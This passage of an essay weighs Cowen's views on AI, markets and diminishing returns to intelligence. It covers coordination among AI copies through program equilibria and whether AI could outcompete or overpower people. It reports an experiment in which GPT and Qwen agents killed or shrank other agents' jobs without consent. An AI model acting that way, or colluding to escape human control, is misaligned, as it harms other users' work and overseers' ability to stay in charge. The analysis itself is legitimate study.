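*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, suggests that general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents that have different skills and are not generally intelligent on their own. It proposes governing such networks partly through carefully designed markets. Cowen had similarly told Patel that he thought AI agents would "replicate markets on their own", with property rights and currencies, and that this would show that Hayek was right about how decentralized systems develop.

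Agents have become more numerous, but so far they are less diverse than this forecast suggests. The same few general models write code, solve physics problems and prove theorems, and developers often build a team by running many copies of one of them. A market of such copies would have many traders but only a few ways of thinking, which is less variety than Hayek's argument for competition relies on.

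There is also a serious argument that advanced systems could act as one even if they started out separate. In 2019 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, argued that AI would greatly increase economies of scale. Companies stop growing partly because their employees want different things, so owners have to pay for supervision and people waste time on office politics. AI copies with the same goal would avoid much of this, and an organization made of them could grow far larger than any company today.

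Systems with different goals might cooperate by reading each other's code. Suppose two systems must each decide whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each gains 3. If neither does, each gains 1. If only one cooperates, it gains nothing and the other gains 5. Each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, so both refuse and gain 1. But suppose each system hands the decision to a program that can read the other's program. If both submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and refuses otherwise, they both cooperate and gain 3. Neither has a reason to switch to a different program, because the other's program would then refuse and the system that switched would gain at most 1. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analyzed such arrangements in 2004 and called them program equilibria.

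People can't make such deals, because they can't read each other's minds. AI systems can't easily make them yet either. Each would have to confirm that the program it was reading was the one running, and nobody can reliably tell from a model's weights what it will do in a new situation. The agents in *Worse Together* didn't cooperate automatically, even though all the agents in a team ran on the same model. When they shared the computing budget, the GPT and Qwen agents killed or shrank other agents' jobs without consent 4 to 7 times per run. The Opus 5 agents never did this. How an AI treats its copies evidently depends on its training, so a future developer could probably train for much closer cooperation.

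Cowen told Patel that if one mind understood or controlled everything, people would have to worry a great deal about its "corruptibility". He therefore wanted enough transparency in the right places, rather than a world that any single mind could fully understand.

### Winning without mastering the world

An AI can outdo people without mastering the world, because most of the limits on what it can know, such as chaos and intractability, apply to people as well. This is compatible with Cowen's belief that returns to intelligence diminish. The two ideas seem to conflict mainly because people use them to answer different questions.

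A small forecasting advantage near the limit of what anyone can know helps little when people use the forecast directly, but it can decide almost every contest that lasts long enough. Suppose the best possible forecaster would give an event a 52% chance and ordinary traders give it 50%. The better forecast would hardly help someone planning a harvest. But a trader who used it to bet at even odds on 10,000 independent events like this one could expect to win about 5,200 bets, with a standard deviation of about 50, and would have only about a 1 in 30,000 chance of losing more bets than it won.

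AI systems may also have advantages other than deeper understanding. A model that was only as good as an expert could work at all hours, examine thousands of opportunities at once and use what it learned in one place everywhere else. Cowen's doubt about extra copies is weaker here than in research. A company that can watch every market has an advantage over one that can watch ten, even if the billionth copy would add nothing to a drug trial.

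In a 2014 article for Vox, the journalist Timothy B. Lee argued that such advantages would matter less than people fear. He wrote that real intelligence requires a lot of practical experience, that machines depend on people to keep them running, and that power comes more from relationships than from intelligence. He also argued that intelligence, like other goods, would become less valuable as it became more common.

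Some of this has aged better than the rest. Surgery and running a shop still take experience to learn, but copies of a model can pool theirs, so a model running a thousand shops gains a thousand years of experience every year. Machines still need people to build and repair power stations. Relationships matter too, though an AI that advises millions of people every day has many of them. Lee's point about abundance is correct if many rival systems are about equally intelligent. Each then gains little from being clever, just as a trader gains little from news that everyone has read. But this doesn't protect people who are much less capable than all of those systems, just as people who did sums for a living weren't helped when computers made arithmetic almost free.

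Cowen forecast large but familiar change. He told Patel that AI might have an effect like a hundred copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, and that it would bring back the faster progress of the early twentieth century. He thought this would be excellent but "not a science fiction novel". Patel replied that going from V-2 rockets to the Moon in a couple of decades was a crazy pace.

If returns to intelligence diminish and other bottlenecks remain, we should expect physics, medicine and economic growth to improve more slowly than AI itself, and each new model to add less in subjects where earlier ones came close to the limit. These premises give no reason to think that people will keep up with AI or stay in charge of it.

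The argument from relative advantage supports the forecast that AI will beat people wherever they compete directly, as in trading, hacking, advertising and eventually most office work. It gives no reason to expect AI to find a theory of quantum gravity, because being slightly better than other physicists isn't enough to find one. It also doesn't show that an AI could overpower humanity in a single attempt. A trader with a 52% chance of winning each bet is almost certain to be ahead after 10,000 bets, but has a 48% chance of losing the first.

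An AI can be far ahead of people without dominating other AIs, for example if several companies have models of similar ability. Cowen expects this kind of world. He told Patel that people who fear AI tend to picture "little people" facing one big monster, whereas he starts from decentralization and competition. He added that his view might be more pessimistic in some ways, because nobody can simply legislate safety when there are many competitors. One system could still pull ahead if it improved itself much faster than the others, or if merging them were profitable. Neither would require one system to hold all the world's knowledge.
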